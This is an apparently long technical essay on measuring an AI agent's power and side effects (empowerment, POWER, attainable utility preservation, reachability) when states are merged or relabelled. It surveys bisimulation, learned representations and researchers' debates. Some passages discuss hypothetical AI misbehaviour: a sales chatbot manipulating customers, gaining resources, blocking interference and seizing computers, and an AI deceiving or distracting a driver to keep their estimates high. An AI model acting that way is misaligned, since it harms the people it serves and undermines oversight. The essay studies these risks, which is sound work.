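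Now suppose the modeller cares whether the lamp is on in y, and so gives lit y and dark y different labels. If the lamp changes at random, this adds only one group, because the lamp's setting in R doesn't help to predict its setting in y. If the lamp keeps its setting, refinement also has to separate lit R from dark R, and then the lit hallway from the dark hallway, which makes nine groups. So the method keeps any detail that helps to predict a label. A modeller deciding whether to include a clock or a record of past events in the state still has to choose the labels, but can let the computer work out whether either detail helps to predict them.

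### Without labels, everything merges

If the model has no labels and no rewards, refinement starts with all the states in one group and stops at once. Every action in every state leads into that group with certainty:

$$P(S \mid s,a) = 1 \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

The transition condition therefore holds, and the merged model has a single state that every action leads back to. If a measure of power keeps its value under every merger that satisfies the transition condition, it must give every original state the same score as that single state, so an agent in an open hall scores the same as an agent in a locked cupboard.

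The same thing happens in an example with four states and one action in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*. If no state has a reward, all four are bisimilar. Once one state has a positive reward, however small, it forms its own group, and the others stay together only if they have exactly the same probability of reaching it.

So a useful measure cannot be invariant under all mergers of states with matching transitions. Someone has to choose a labelling of the states, and the measure can then be invariant under mergers of such states that also share a label.

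### Scores that survive merging

Once the labels are fixed, each of the four measures has a version that merging does not change. In these versions, sensor readings, rewards and target sets depend only on labels.

For empowerment, take a sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ chosen in advance. The probability of passing through the groups $G_1, \dots, G_n$, starting from a state in $G_0$, is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(G_t \mid G_{t-1}, a_t).$$

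Given the actions taken, the probability of ending in each group depends on the starting state only through that state's group. Each group has one label, so merging doesn't change the channel from actions to labels or its capacity.

POWER with rewards on labels uses a lifted prior, so the earlier proof for lifted priors applies. AUP with auxiliary rewards on labels follows in the same way, because both attainable utilities in each term stay the same. For reachability, let $W_n(s)$ be the best discounted probability of reaching a given label within $n$ steps. It equals 1 in states with that label, and elsewhere

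$$W_{n+1}(s) = \gamma_r \max_a \sum_G P(G \mid s,a)\, W_n(G),$$

which again depends only on the group of $s$.

The versions defined over full states lack this property. In the 14-state building, they give the following results for a patient agent, with red as the no-op:

| | Over all 14 states | Over labels |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment of L and R, one step | 1 and 1 bits | 0 and 1 bits |
| POWER of L and R, IID uniform rewards | 0.62 and 0.62 | 0.50 and 0.67 |
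| AUP penalty for entering L | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Relative reachability penalty for entering L, over final outcomes | 0.50 | 0.67 |

On the full list, the two rooms tie on empowerment and POWER. The labels restore the values for the original building.

A modeller could instead merge states that behave alike first and then apply the full-state formulas to the groups. The score would no longer depend on how many copies of a state the original list contained, because the coarsest grouping is unique. But it would still depend on distinctions nobody cares about. Heitzig and Potham's recursion, which counts every state as a goal, gave L more power when the model recorded two landings on the way to x. Refinement would not merge those landings, because they are different numbers of steps from x, so L would keep its advantage. Scoring over labels avoids this if the landings share the label "on the way".

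### Matching up actions

Bisimulation compares the same action in both states, so it separates two rooms that differ only in which button does what. Ravindran and Barto, in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, proposed a more general test that also translates the actions. A homomorphism consists of a map $f$ from the states to a smaller set of states and, for each state $s$, a map $g_s$ from its actions to the actions of the smaller model. The reward must stay the same, and

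$$P'\big(f(s), g_s(a), f(s')\big) = \sum_{s'' :\, f(s'') = f(s')} P(s,a,s'').$$

Their example is a square grid with the goal in one corner. The grid is symmetric about a diagonal, so going east from a cell on one side matches going north from its mirror image. A homomorphism merges each cell with its mirror image, while bisimulation can't reduce the grid at all.

With homomorphisms, the collapse argument also applies to unlabelled states that have different numbers of available actions. A homomorphism can translate all of a state's actions into one, so the whole model still shrinks to one state.

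With labels fixed, POWER keeps its value under a homomorphism, because Ravindran and Barto showed that state-action pairs with the same image have the same optimal value. Empowerment, however, can change. Suppose a lift takes the agent to R or, equally often, to a room R′ where the buttons are swapped, so that green leads to z and red leads to y. If the two rooms are merged by matching the buttons that lead to the same state, the agent can choose y or z, so the lift's two-step empowerment is 1 bit. In the original model, an agent that fixes its button presses before entering the lift gets y or z with equal probability whatever it plans, so the lift's empowerment is 0 bits. The two models agree only if the agent can see which room it has reached before pressing a button and knows how the buttons work there.

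A second lift always leads to a room with broken buttons, where chance picks y or z. For any fixed sequence of presses, both lifts give the same probabilities of every sequence of labels, which makes them trace equivalent. In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009) compare trace equivalence with bisimulation and find that the relationship between them changes with how much of the state the agent can observe. Empowerment with actions chosen in advance depends only on these label probabilities, so it is 0 bits for both lifts. The POWER of a patient agent is 2/3 in the first lift and 1/2 in the second, because POWER lets the agent look before it chooses. Bisimulation keeps the lifts separate, which is necessary for a measure that lets the agent react to what it sees.

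Finding the symmetries is harder than refining a partition. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that it is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same except for the names of their nodes, though existing graph software usually does well. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, extend the definition of a homomorphism to models built from inputs and outputs. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) loosens the definition, requiring only a linear relationship between the value functions of the two models. That suits a planner who wants a policy that remains optimal in the original model, but it may not preserve a power score, which depends on the values themselves.

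### Strategic power among several agents

A related result covers groups of agents who take turns. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) represents a decision procedure as a tree. One agent moves at each branching point, and each endpoint has a label, such as "the bill passes". An agent has strategic power over a set of labels if it can guarantee an endpoint with a label in that set, whatever the others do. In the paper's model of the United States Constitution, Congress can guarantee from the start that a bill passes or that it fails, since it can override a veto or reject the bill, while the President can guarantee neither.

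Naumov and Tao's version of bisimulation relates the points of two such trees. Related endpoints must have the same label, and related points must have related ancestors. If an agent can get from one point to another by its own uninterrupted moves, the same agent must be able to make a matching move from the related point in the other tree. Naumov and Tao prove that each agent has strategic power over exactly the same sets of labels at any two related points.

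The lemma needs no probabilities and no prior over goals. It also allows mergers that the test for MDPs forbids, because several moves in a row by one agent can match a single move. These mergers would remove the two landings between L and x. That would not change strategic power, which depends on what an agent can guarantee and not on how soon, but it could change a discounted score such as POWER.

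Here too, the labels at the endpoints keep the states from all merging into one. If every endpoint had the same label, each agent could guarantee the only possible result from any state. Naumov and Tao's definition rules this out by requiring at least two alternatives.

### Near-copies

Exact bisimulation is fragile. Modellers usually estimate probabilities from data, and a difference in the third decimal place is enough to separate two states. Bisimulation metrics replace the yes-or-no test with a distance. For labelled states, one such distance is the smallest solution of

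$$D(s,t) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}[\ell(s) \neq \ell(t)] + \gamma \max_a T_D\big(P_s^a, P_t^a\big),$$

where $\ell(s)$ is the label of $s$, the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise, and $P_s^a$ is the distribution over next states. $T_D$ is the Kantorovich distance. If one pictures each distribution as a heap of earth, it is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, when moving a unit of earth from $u$ to $v$ costs $D(u,v)$. To find $D$, a computer starts with all distances at zero and applies the right-hand side repeatedly.

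*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses the difference in rewards, $\lvert r(s)-r(t)\rvert$, where this formula has the indicator. It proves that the resulting distance $d_r$ limits the difference in optimal value when rewards lie between 0 and 1:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\lvert V_r^*(s) - V_r^*(t)\rvert \le d_r(s,t).$$

A bound on POWER follows in two steps. If rewards depend only on labels, two states with the same label have the same reward, and two states with different labels have rewards at most 1 apart. The reward difference is therefore never larger than the indicator, so $d_r(s,t) \le D(s,t)$ for every reward function. And if $s$ and $t$ have the same label, their current rewards cancel in the difference between their POWERs. Averaging over any prior on labels then gives

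$$\lvert \text{POWER}(s) - \text{POWER}(t)\rvert \le \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lvert V_r^*(s)-V_r^*(t)\rvert \le \frac{D(s,t)}{\gamma}.$$

$D$ therefore needs to be computed only once for all such priors. For example, suppose a version of room R has exits that misfire one time in ten. The outcomes y and z are permanent and have different labels, so the distance between them is 1. The misfires move a tenth of the probability from one outcome to the other, so $D = 0.1\gamma$ and the POWERs of the two rooms can differ by at most 0.1. With IID uniform rewards, they differ by 0.033. If the prior instead gives one outcome a reward of 1 and the other 0, with either assignment equally likely, they differ by exactly 0.1, so no smaller bound would work for all priors.

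Empowerment is more sensitive than POWER to small differences. Having exits that misfire one time in a hundred changes POWER by at most 0.01, but lowers the room's empowerment by 0.08 bits.

Merging states that are only nearly alike adds another error, which can build up as the agent passes through many slightly wrong groups. If a modeller merges states within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a chosen centre, the error in $(1-\gamma)V^*$ is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount factor of 0.99, keeping this bound below 0.1 requires an $\varepsilon$ below 0.0005. The bound is often pessimistic, and in tests on a five-by-five grid it became looser as $\gamma$ rose. Another metric in the same tests took between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the computing time, but at high $\gamma$ it jumped from merging no states to merging all of them.

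Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, gave a fast algorithm for deciding whether two MDPs are exactly equivalent. They also proved that finding the smallest MDP within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of a given MDP is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Practical systems often use a distance that takes less computation because it depends only on how one policy behaves. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a distance can be zero between two states where the policy acts differently, as long as the average rewards match. The paper replaces the difference between average rewards with the average difference in reward over pairs of actions. Any distance tied to one policy also ignores options that the policy never uses, which is a problem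 for measuring power. If an agent always leaves R for y, the distance can be zero between R and a room whose only exit leads to y, even though R also has an exit to z.

The same methods now help to train language-model agents. *BIPACE* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) modifies a training method that compares steps only if their observations match exactly. On a set of simulated household tasks, 34.2% of the groups early in training contained a single step, leaving nothing to compare. Grouping steps by the similarity of the model's internal activations reduced this to 17.3%. The new grouping, together with a change in how the method credits actions, raised the success rate from 90.8% to 97.1%. These groups reflect how the current policy processes its observations, so they are better suited to training than to a power score.

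### Learning what to ignore

Refinement needs a complete model of the world. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, ask whether an agent can learn to ignore irrelevant details without a model or a reward, by maximising its empowerment. Their agent has a set of skills, each a policy. It starts in $s_0$, follows a skill $Z$, and is in state $S^+$ at a random later time. Its empowerment is the largest possible value of $I(Z; S^+ \mid s_0)$.

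To estimate this, such agents train a neural network to guess the skill from the starting state and the later state. Bastankhah and colleagues divide what the network learns into a forward representation of the starting state and a backward representation of the later one. They assume that both are minimal, meaning that two states share a representation exactly when they always lead to the same guess.

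The forward representation groups states by what the agent can do next. For example, a spot in a maze has the same forward representation whatever the colour of the walls. The backward representation groups states by how the agent got there. Suppose a door is randomly locked half the time. The same skills lead the agent to the locked door and the open door, so both have the same backward representation. Their forward representations differ because the open door lets the agent go further.

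In a small test, Bastankhah and colleagues took two states with the same forward representation and forced them to share a backward representation too. Estimated empowerment at the starting state fell from 0.69 nats (one bit) to zero. Earlier methods had used a single representation as both the forward and the backward one.

Their theorem on relabelled actions applies when every action in one state has a counterpart in another state that leads to each next state with the same probability. The skills that maximise empowerment then take corresponding actions in the two states, and the forward representations are the same. If two versions of a game swap the buttons for "jump" and "crouch", the agent learns one jumping skill and presses the correct button in each version. A homomorphism also matches actions, but the theorem's condition is stricter because a homomorphism only requires the next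 states to belong to the same groups.

### Noise that the agent cannot control

The main theorem divides the state into three parts. The agent can affect $y$ but not $w$, which influences $y$ as wind influences a drone. The remaining part, $e$, neither responds to the agent nor influences $y$. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that at least one set of empowerment-maximising skills ignores $e$. This is because $e$ carries no information about the skill, and a policy that ignores $e$ can achieve whatever a policy that reacts to it can.

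The theorem does not rule out other optimal skills that react to $e$. To conclude that both representations ignore $e$, Bastankhah and colleagues also assume that the representations are minimal, that the policies use as little information about the state as possible, and that the noise can get from any value to any other. A version for noise that depends on $w$ needs a further assumption.

The proof concludes that empowerment over the full state equals empowerment over $y$ and $w$ alone, which is the more useful claim for someone computing scores. But the proof assumes that, once the skill is known, the later value of $e$ is independent of the later value of the rest of the state. That assumption fails if $e$ tracks the time, because both values are taken at the same random moment.

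For example, suppose the agent puts its key at the front or the back of a turntable, which then makes half a turn at every step. At a discount factor of 0.9, seeing the key at a random later time reveals only 0.002 bits about the agent's choice. Suppose there is also a lamp that switches on or off at every step. The agent can't affect the lamp and the lamp doesn't affect the turntable, so the lamp counts as $e$. But it shows whether the number of steps is odd or even, so the key and the lamp together reveal the choice, and empowerment is 1 bit. The backward representation therefore has to include the lamp.

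The equality holds if fresh noise replaces the old at every step, as with the random lamp in the building. It also holds if the reading comes after a fixed number of steps and the skills may depend on the step count. A modeller can then drop such noise before computing empowerment, without assuming anything about minimal representations. Dropping it may change POWER, however, if the prior assigns rewards to each full state separately.

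### Details that the representations miss or keep

Bastankhah and colleagues also show that two states can differ even when both of their representations match. In their counterexample, every action leads to states H and K with equal probability, so H and K have the same backward representation. Each state has three actions. The first always leads to one outcome and the second always leads to another. The third leads to these two outcomes with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 from H, but 0.5 each from K. An agent that maximises empowerment never uses the third action, because its results are a mixture of the other two actions' results, so H and K also have the same forward representation.

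Bisimulation would keep H and K separate, but this isn't necessary for measuring empowerment or POWER. Both states have 1 bit of empowerment. They also have equal POWER, because a blend of two outcomes is never worth more than the better of the two, whatever rewards the outcomes have. The difference between H and K matters for a measure based on how people actually behave, because someone might choose the third action by mistake.

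Under stronger conditions, merging loses no information about what the agent can control. Suppose $y$ and $w$ change deterministically, and for any two of their values there is a starting point from which the agent can reach both in exactly $n$ steps. Then the backward representations learned from $n$-step empowerment distinguish all the values. In 50 random deterministic models with five states each, Bastankhah and colleagues found no two states with the same backward representation.

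This guarantee is less desirable for a power score. In the building, the representation would ignore the random lamp but still distinguish the two coat pegs, because the agent controls which one it uses, so Room L would still have 1 bit of empowerment. Treating the pegs as one outcome requires a labelling.

### Experiments with added noise

Bastankhah and colleagues tested these ideas in three simulated environments, to which they added random numbers that changed gradually over time and affected nothing else:

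| Environment | Original state | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, a point moving through a maze | 2 numbers | 5 numbers |
| Ant, a four-legged walking robot | 29 numbers | 10 numbers |
| Kitchen, a robot arm seen through a camera | 64 × 64 colour image | 10 × 10 colour patch |

They varied one part of the state at a time and measured how much the learned representation changed. In all three environments, the representation's variance was roughly a thousand times larger or more when they varied the original state than when they varied the noise. Agents that learned a task from these representations earned more reward than agents that learned from the raw, noisy state. In PointMaze, a linear formula could recover the point's position from the representation almost perfectly. The representations were also insensitive to kinds of noise that had not occurred in training, even with much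 larger networks.

These experiments measured representations and task rewards, but not whether power scores stayed the same. They do suggest that the minimality assumptions matter little in practice, since the training method did nothing to enforce them.

In a PointMaze comparison, a neural-network version of bisimulation ignored noise that was independent from step to step but picked up noise that was correlated over time. The method trains a model to predict the next state, and correlated noise helps with that prediction. Exact partition refinement doesn't have this problem. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that if rewards don't depend on $e$, merging all groups that differ only in $e$ still gives a bisimulation. The coarsest grouping therefore ignores the noise, but the neural network did not find that grouping.

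The AC-State method learns by predicting which action led from one observation to a later one. It largely ignored the noise when 95% of the behaviour in its training data was independent of the noise, but encoded more of it as that share fell to 60% and 20%.

The learned bisimulation also depended on the reward. When the reward concerned only the point's horizontal position, the representation became much less sensitive to its vertical position. Bastankhah and colleagues consider this a limitation because a later task might need the vertical position. For a power score, this lower sensitivity is an advantage if the people whose goals the score covers don't care about vertical position, and a mistake otherwise.

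## Deciding who fixes the representation

A computer can merge states that behave alike, but only after someone has labelled them. Between 2019 and 2021, AI safety researchers argued online about what should determine which differences between states count. Turner held that the agent's own sensors and controls determine this, while Krakovna held that the list of states depends on what people care about. Turner also argued that the AUP penalty doesn't require a good description of the world's states.

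### The agent's interface

Turner's essay *MDPs are not subjective* (online by 26 May 2021 and also titled *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*) uses the example of Pac-Man without its score. Most reward functions lead a patient agent to avoid the ghost, because dying leaves it stuck on a single game-over screen. A critic could object that this screen might actually be "5 googolplex" different states that look alike to us, in which case most reward functions would favour dying at once.

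Turner once accepted this objection and later rejected it. Engineers who train a policy write code that turns the game into an input and the policy's output into a move. If what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees now and its latest action, these two encodings and the game's dynamics determine the MDP, so the modeller doesn't have to invent any part of it. The claim about 5 googolplex states then becomes a claim about the input that can be checked, and it is false. A screen with a million pixels and 16.8 million colours can show about $10^{7{,}200{,}000}$ images, whereas a googolplex is a 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros.

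A commenter, Adam, agreed with the conclusion but thought the argument only moved the subjective choice to the interface. Someone could encode Pac-Man with three states: the start, caught by the ghost, and living happily ever after. Under an IID prior, both directions would have a POWER of 1/2. Adam expected practical needs to rule out the extremes, since three states are too few to play well and 5 googolplex are too many to work with.

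Turner replied that a prediction can be objective even if the encoding isn't unique. A forecaster lists the encodings that engineers might supply, fixes a distribution of goals for each, and works out what the theory predicts. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the agent's camera is too blurred to tell the storeroom's three coat pegs apart, and a 20% chance that it is sharp enough. With IID goals over what the camera shows, a patient agent should enter room L with probability 1/3 in the first case and 3/5 in the second. The overall probability is about 0.39, and the forecaster can calculate it without deciding whether the pegs are "really" one outcome.

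Turner also thought it plausible, but did not claim, that the choice of encoding makes little difference to such predictions in practice. The building is a small counterexample, because a sharper camera changes which room is best for most goals.

### The chatbot that keeps typing

The critic ofer tested this view with the example of a salesperson chatbot. Each episode is one conversation, and the state is all the text so far. ofer asked whether that text includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. Turner agreed with ofer that if it does, no message can leave the chatbot with fewer options, and POWER under an IID prior is constant.

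Suppose the chatbot first sends a polite or a rude message and then sends three more, choosing each from two options. The customer leaves after a rude first message and stays after a polite one. If the transcript keeps growing either way, eight transcripts remain possible after each first message, and a patient agent has a POWER of 8/9. If the transcript stops when the customer leaves, POWER after the rude message is 1/2. As Turner says, a programmer can find out which case applies by reading the code, but POWER then depends on whether the program keeps writing to the transcript after the customer has left.

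ofer and Turner disagreed about whether the constant score was a problem. ofer thought that a capable enough chatbot might manipulate the customer, gain resources and stop anyone from interfering. This would be a case of instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to favour the same intermediate steps. Turner answered that no agent is more capable than an optimal one, and that optimal policies in the text-only model have no such tendency. If ofer meant a world with resources to gain and people who might interfere, that was a different model and would have different POWER.

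ofer then described such a world. The state gives the position of every atom on an Earth-like planet, the chatbot's words appear there by magic, and the reward is the money the customer pays. The best message might well be one that takes over most of the world's computers. Turner replied that nothing in this world can stop the words from appearing, so if every sequence of messages leads to its own state, the model has the same structure as one in which the agent writes strings into numbered slots. One reward function may favour a takeover, but instrumental convergence is a claim about most of them.

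ofer's answer was to weight each goal by how likely people are to meet an AI system that pursues it, which favours goals with short descriptions. Turner had no objection to putting such a prior into POWER, and expected that the structured goals people actually give AI systems would still produce instrumental convergence. The two never settled the matter, and Turner eventually left the discussion.

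The interface determines which differences an agent can respond to, but an agent may be able to read every comma in a transcript without having a goal that depends on commas. A prediction therefore needs the distribution of goals as well as the interface, and an IID prior over transcripts is a poor guess at that distribution.

Turner later became more critical of this work. In an edit to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* dated 16 May 2023, Turner calls the essay correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", and faults its account of what reward functions do in training. In another later note, Turner withdrew an old defence of studying optimal policies. Turner now thinks the theorems are about utility functions over an agent's "internal planning ontology", meaning the concepts it plans with. This weakens the case for the interface,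 because engineers can read the encodings in their own code but not the concepts a trained network uses.

ofer remained a critic but shifted ground. In a comment of May 2022 on *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, ofer objected that the theorems generally don't apply to stochastic environments and may fail when the state graph has cycles. Neither complaint concerns the choice of states.

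### What people care about

Krakovna worked out a different criterion in 2019, while discussing AUP with Turner and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. She considers every list of states that respects the true reward, meaning the list never merges two situations that differ in their worth to people. An impact measure is representation-invariant if it has the same values on all of these lists.

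The restriction to such lists is essential. Without it, the set would include the list that puts everything into one state. On that list, any action leads to the same state as doing nothing, so its impact is zero. A measure that had to agree across all lists would therefore be zero everywhere. (Partition refinement without labels ends in the same one-state model.)

Krakovna gives the example of a room where people care only whether it contains a vase. The coarsest list of states that respects their values is "vase" and "no vase", and one auxiliary reward function rewards "vase". Another modeller also records whether the vase is green or blue. If the function gives both colours the same reward, attainable utility doesn't change. But if the modeller draws random rewards on the finer list, green and blue vases get different rewards, and painting the vase incurs a penalty. Krakovna concludes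 that attainable utility is invariant to the choice of states only if the designer defines it over the coarsest list.

Reachability of single states is not invariant, because the finer list splits the target "vase" into "green vase" and "blue vase". Krakovna repairs this by allowing sets of states as targets, so that "green or blue" can stand in for "vase". The sets have to come from the coarsest list, because counting every possible set on the finer list changes the penalty. With two states, vase and no vase, there are three non-empty sets, and permanently breaking the vase makes one of them unreachable. With three states, green vase, blue vase and no vase, there are seven non-empty sets, and breaking the vase makes three of them unreachable, so the penalty rises from 1/3 to 3/7.

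To be usable in computation, the criterion must also keep the next state predictable after states are merged. A vase in the middle of a shelf and a vase about to roll off the edge may have the same true reward now, but merging those two states would make the next state unpredictable. The coarsest usable list of states is therefore the coarsest bisimulation, with the true reward as the label.

A list that includes every distinction one person cares about may also omit some that matter to another. If a second person cares about the vase's colour, the shared list must separate green from blue. Including more people can add distinctions but never remove them. A designer who serves millions of people could end up with a very long list, and would still have to decide how much weight to give each distinction.

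### Physics and the need for human input

All of this assumes that someone knows the true reward. Daniel Filan argued in the 2019 discussions that impact measures could hardly do without something close to that knowledge. At the level of fundamental physics, switching on a computer that does anything important changes the world a great deal. Its heat moves the particles of the air, and later weather is different. People do things at different times because they are waiting for a program or because the computer has redirected traffic, so they meet different people and have different children. To call any such plan low-impact, a measure would need a representation very close to the one people use to judge how good a world is. Filan suspected that building this representation would take as much human input as teaching a machine human values directly, and that after doing so one could drop the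 impact measure. (Filan called this an impression rather than a belief.)

Krakovna put a similar worry at the top of her list of concerns. Heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules could dominate any measure that ignores human values, and random utility functions would mostly reward particular arrangements of molecules. A cubic metre of air holds about $2.5\times10^{25}$ molecules. If a utility function averages one independent term for each molecule and one for the vase, the vase gets less than one part in $10^{25}$ of the weight.

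Less precise sensors would help, since an agent that can't see molecules would treat all their arrangements alike, as people do. But people also care about things they can't easily perceive, such as a poisonous gas in the room, to use Krakovna's example. Limiting the agent to human perception would hide the gas along with the harmless molecules. Krakovna suspected that no impact measure could be both useful and entirely neutral about values.

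Krakovna didn't regard that as fatal, because a designer needs only a measure that is easier to build than a full account of human values. A set of auxiliary utilities covering a broad sample of what people care about might be enough. She also pointed to RLSP, a method that infers people's preferences from the state of an agent's surroundings when it arrives, without asking anyone. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it.

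The same issue came up in the comments on Turner's essay *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019). A reader worried that finding out what has a high impact on people requires a detailed understanding of their values. Another reader, Matthew Barnett, replied that an agent maximising a slightly wrong utility function may do terrible damage, whereas a slightly wrong auxiliary function only makes the penalty a little less accurate. This is a good answer to Filan's suggestion that impact measures would become redundant, but it depends on the errors being slight, which they are not in a function made up almost entirely of air molecules.

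Kaj Sotala, also commenting on TurnTrout's essay, gave an example in which the right list of states changed over time. American law once held that a landowner controlled everything above the land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". Nobody needed to specify a height limit until there were aeroplanes. Congress then declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A list of states that ignored height would have covered everyone's concerns in 1850 but not a century later. An AI system that gives people new abilities could make a list obsolete in the same way.

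By May 2021, Krakovna treated human preferences as an input to the measure. She told AXRP (2021) that learning an explicit low-impact term from information about people's preferences might give a more interpretable reward function than general value learning, though she was not very certain.

### Whether AUP is about states

Turner objected to the whole framing, arguing that relative reachability in the real world needs a way to turn observations into world states, a distance between those states, and weights for how much each one matters. It would also have to keep working when the agent's basic concepts change. AUP instead measures how well the agent could string together favourable sequences of actions and observations, which requires only an ordinary predictive model. In an MDP, the penalty refers to states only because the agent's observations there are states.

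Two thought experiments support this position. The first compares two actions: one rotates a vast, forever inaccessible shell of the universe by 180 degrees, and the other ruins the planet except for what we need to survive. Relative reachability gives the rotation the maximum penalty, because the agent can no longer reach anything like the states it could have reached by doing nothing. Attainable utility ranks the ruined planet as worse. In the second, somebody permanently paints part of a wall yellow. The agent can no longer reach any state with a bare wall, but if its utility depends on what its camera shows, it can look elsewhere.

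Shah agreed that the penalty depends on the state, but thought one can describe its overall effect without mentioning states. AUP discourages an agent from gaining resources and from making irreversible changes, because both alter what the agent could achieve under many utility functions. Shah compared this to explaining why someone is about to leave the house by describing their plans, even though an observer could use their shoes to predict it. He thought AUP and relative reachability differed less deeply than Turner claimed. AUP penalizes the yellow paint less because utility functions tend to depend on only a few aspects of the state, and relative reachability could get the same benefit by using features.

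Filan suggested that if AUP does not restrict an agent's effects on the state of the world, "impact measure" is the wrong name for it, and something like "optimisation regularisation" would be better. Krakovna agreed. She was still unsure what the penalty was a function of, and asked for a definition in a partially observed model, where the agent sees only part of the state. Turner later answered briefly that AUP would then use reward functions over sensory inputs. Written out, with $h$ for the history of actions and observations so far and $u$ for a utility function over observations, this gives

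$$\text{Penalty}(h,a) = \sum_i \big\lvert Q_{u_i}(h,a) - Q_{u_i}(h,\varnothing)\big\rvert, \qquad Q_u(h,a) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1} u(o_t)\,\Big|\,h,a,\pi\Big].$$

The formula depends on the world only through the probabilities of future observations $o_t$, given the history and the agent's actions. Two models that make the same predictions therefore give the same penalty, even if their hidden states differ. For example, splitting the inaccessible stars into any number of states doesn't change the penalty. Turner is right on this point, and relative reachability over hidden states has no such guarantee.

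The definition still depends on what counts as a different observation. Suppose a patient agent can settle on any of ten camera views, each with an independent uniform reward, and that a permanent change is possible now or never. If the change replaces $j$ of the $m$ views with new ones, the same method as for the building gives an expected penalty of

$$\frac{2j}{(m+1)(m+j+1)}$$

for each utility function. Painting a wall that appears in only one view costs 0.015, so Turner's agent does lose very little by looking elsewhere. If the rewards depended on the full state, the paint would change all ten rewards, even for views that don't show the wall, and the penalty would be 0.087. But the choice of camera also matters:

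| | Painting the wall | Breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Camera with the wall in one view and the vase in two | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| Camera with the wall in five views and the vase in one | 0.057 | 0.015 |

With the second camera, the agent has more reason to avoid the paint than the breakage. With either camera, it gets no penalty for an odourless gas that doesn't affect it. Defining utilities over observations therefore means that no one has to choose the hidden states, but someone still has to choose the sensors, and that choice now determines how much each part of the room counts.

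Turner argues that the details of the utilities matter little for the most dangerous actions. An agent that takes over the world can achieve far more under almost any utility function, including a random one over pixels, so the penalty should be large whichever camera the agent uses. This is plausible for large gains in power. The argument doesn't extend to vases or gas, but Turner aimed to prevent catastrophes, not every side effect.

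A second dispute concerned Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that could kick a bucket of water into a pool. Whether this does harm depends on whether someone valued that particular water. One participant argued that if AUP's designer uses information about human preferences, then AUP depends on values, as Armstrong said. If the designer doesn't use it, nothing guarantees that the representation separates the valued bucket from the worthless one. Turner called this a very cogent summary but maintained that the real disagreement was about what a low-impact agent needs to do. Turner also conceded that an ontology can't be as crude as a single state and has to let people represent what they care about, which is close to Krakovna's condition.

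Measuring the effect on people's own attainable utility creates another problem. In a comment on Turner's essay, John Wentworth pointed out that people's utilities depend on variables in their model of the world, which may not correspond to anything real. Someone who believes in ghosts may want the ghosts to be happy. An AI system that preserved this person's estimate of what they could attain would have a reason to deceive them. Turner agreed and gave the example of a driver who is about to realise that their car is heading for a cliff. Distracting the driver would keep their estimate high. He thought the formalism wasn't good enough to serve as an explicit objective, and that AUP tries to avoid the problem by penalising changes in the AI system's own power instead.

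In September 2021, Turner said on the AXRP podcast that the original idea was for an agent to preserve its ability to do many things while being basically unaware of the true human goal. Utilities over observations fit that idea because they require no information about people.

### Choosing by the purpose of the score

Someone who wants to predict what an agent will do should start from its interface. If two situations give the agent the same inputs throughout, its policy can't treat them differently, so the states used to define its goals need at most as much detail as its input history. The forecaster still needs a distribution over goals, and for a trained network this requires evidence about which differences in the input affect its behaviour.

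A designer who wants to limit side effects should choose states based on what people care about, including things the agent can't sense. If the designer merges two situations that people value differently, the penalty can't detect the harm of moving from the better one to the worse one, whatever rewards the designer assigns to the merged states. Keeping equally valued situations separate does no damage as long as they get the same auxiliary reward. When in doubt, the designer should therefore keep the two states separate and give them strongly correlated rewards.

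Comparing agents with different sensors requires a description of the world that belongs to neither. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) separates the events an outside observer can distinguish from the smaller collection an agent can access, and uses the smaller one to formalise the biologist Uexküll's idea of an animal's Umwelt, or perceived world. Under continuity and compactness assumptions, one can simplify the world's dynamics to fit that collection without changing what happens inside the agent. Each agent therefore has its own minimal world model, and scores from two such models measure different things. For example, in a building with four rooms on two floors, a robot that senses its room has 2 bits of empowerment and one that senses only its floor has 1 bit, even if both can drive to every room.

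Scoring both robots by the room they end up in gives each 2 bits, but their sensors should still limit what they can plan. At the panel with two switches, for example, only a robot that can see the wiring can reliably choose the lamp's colour.

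## Which invariances to require, and why bare states cannot supply them all

A modeller can also first decide which rewritings of a model should leave a power score unchanged, and then choose the list of states. Logicians often work this way. Otto (2026), in *Invariance and Expressiveness*, surveys modal logic, which describes what is possible or necessary from a given state, and writes that "invariance conditions determine a level of abstraction". For example, a computer that stores a network as a table has to list the nodes in some order. That order isn't part of the network, so a language for describing networks shouldn't be able to express which node comes first.

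Requiring an invariance also limits what can be expressed. Otto presents a theorem by van Benthem and Rosen about first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all" and "some". The first-order statements that never separate two bisimilar states are exactly those expressible in basic modal logic. Similarly, a power score that must stay the same under a rewriting cannot reflect the difference between the original and the rewritten version, so anyone who proposes an invariance has to argue that this difference never matters.

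### The candidates

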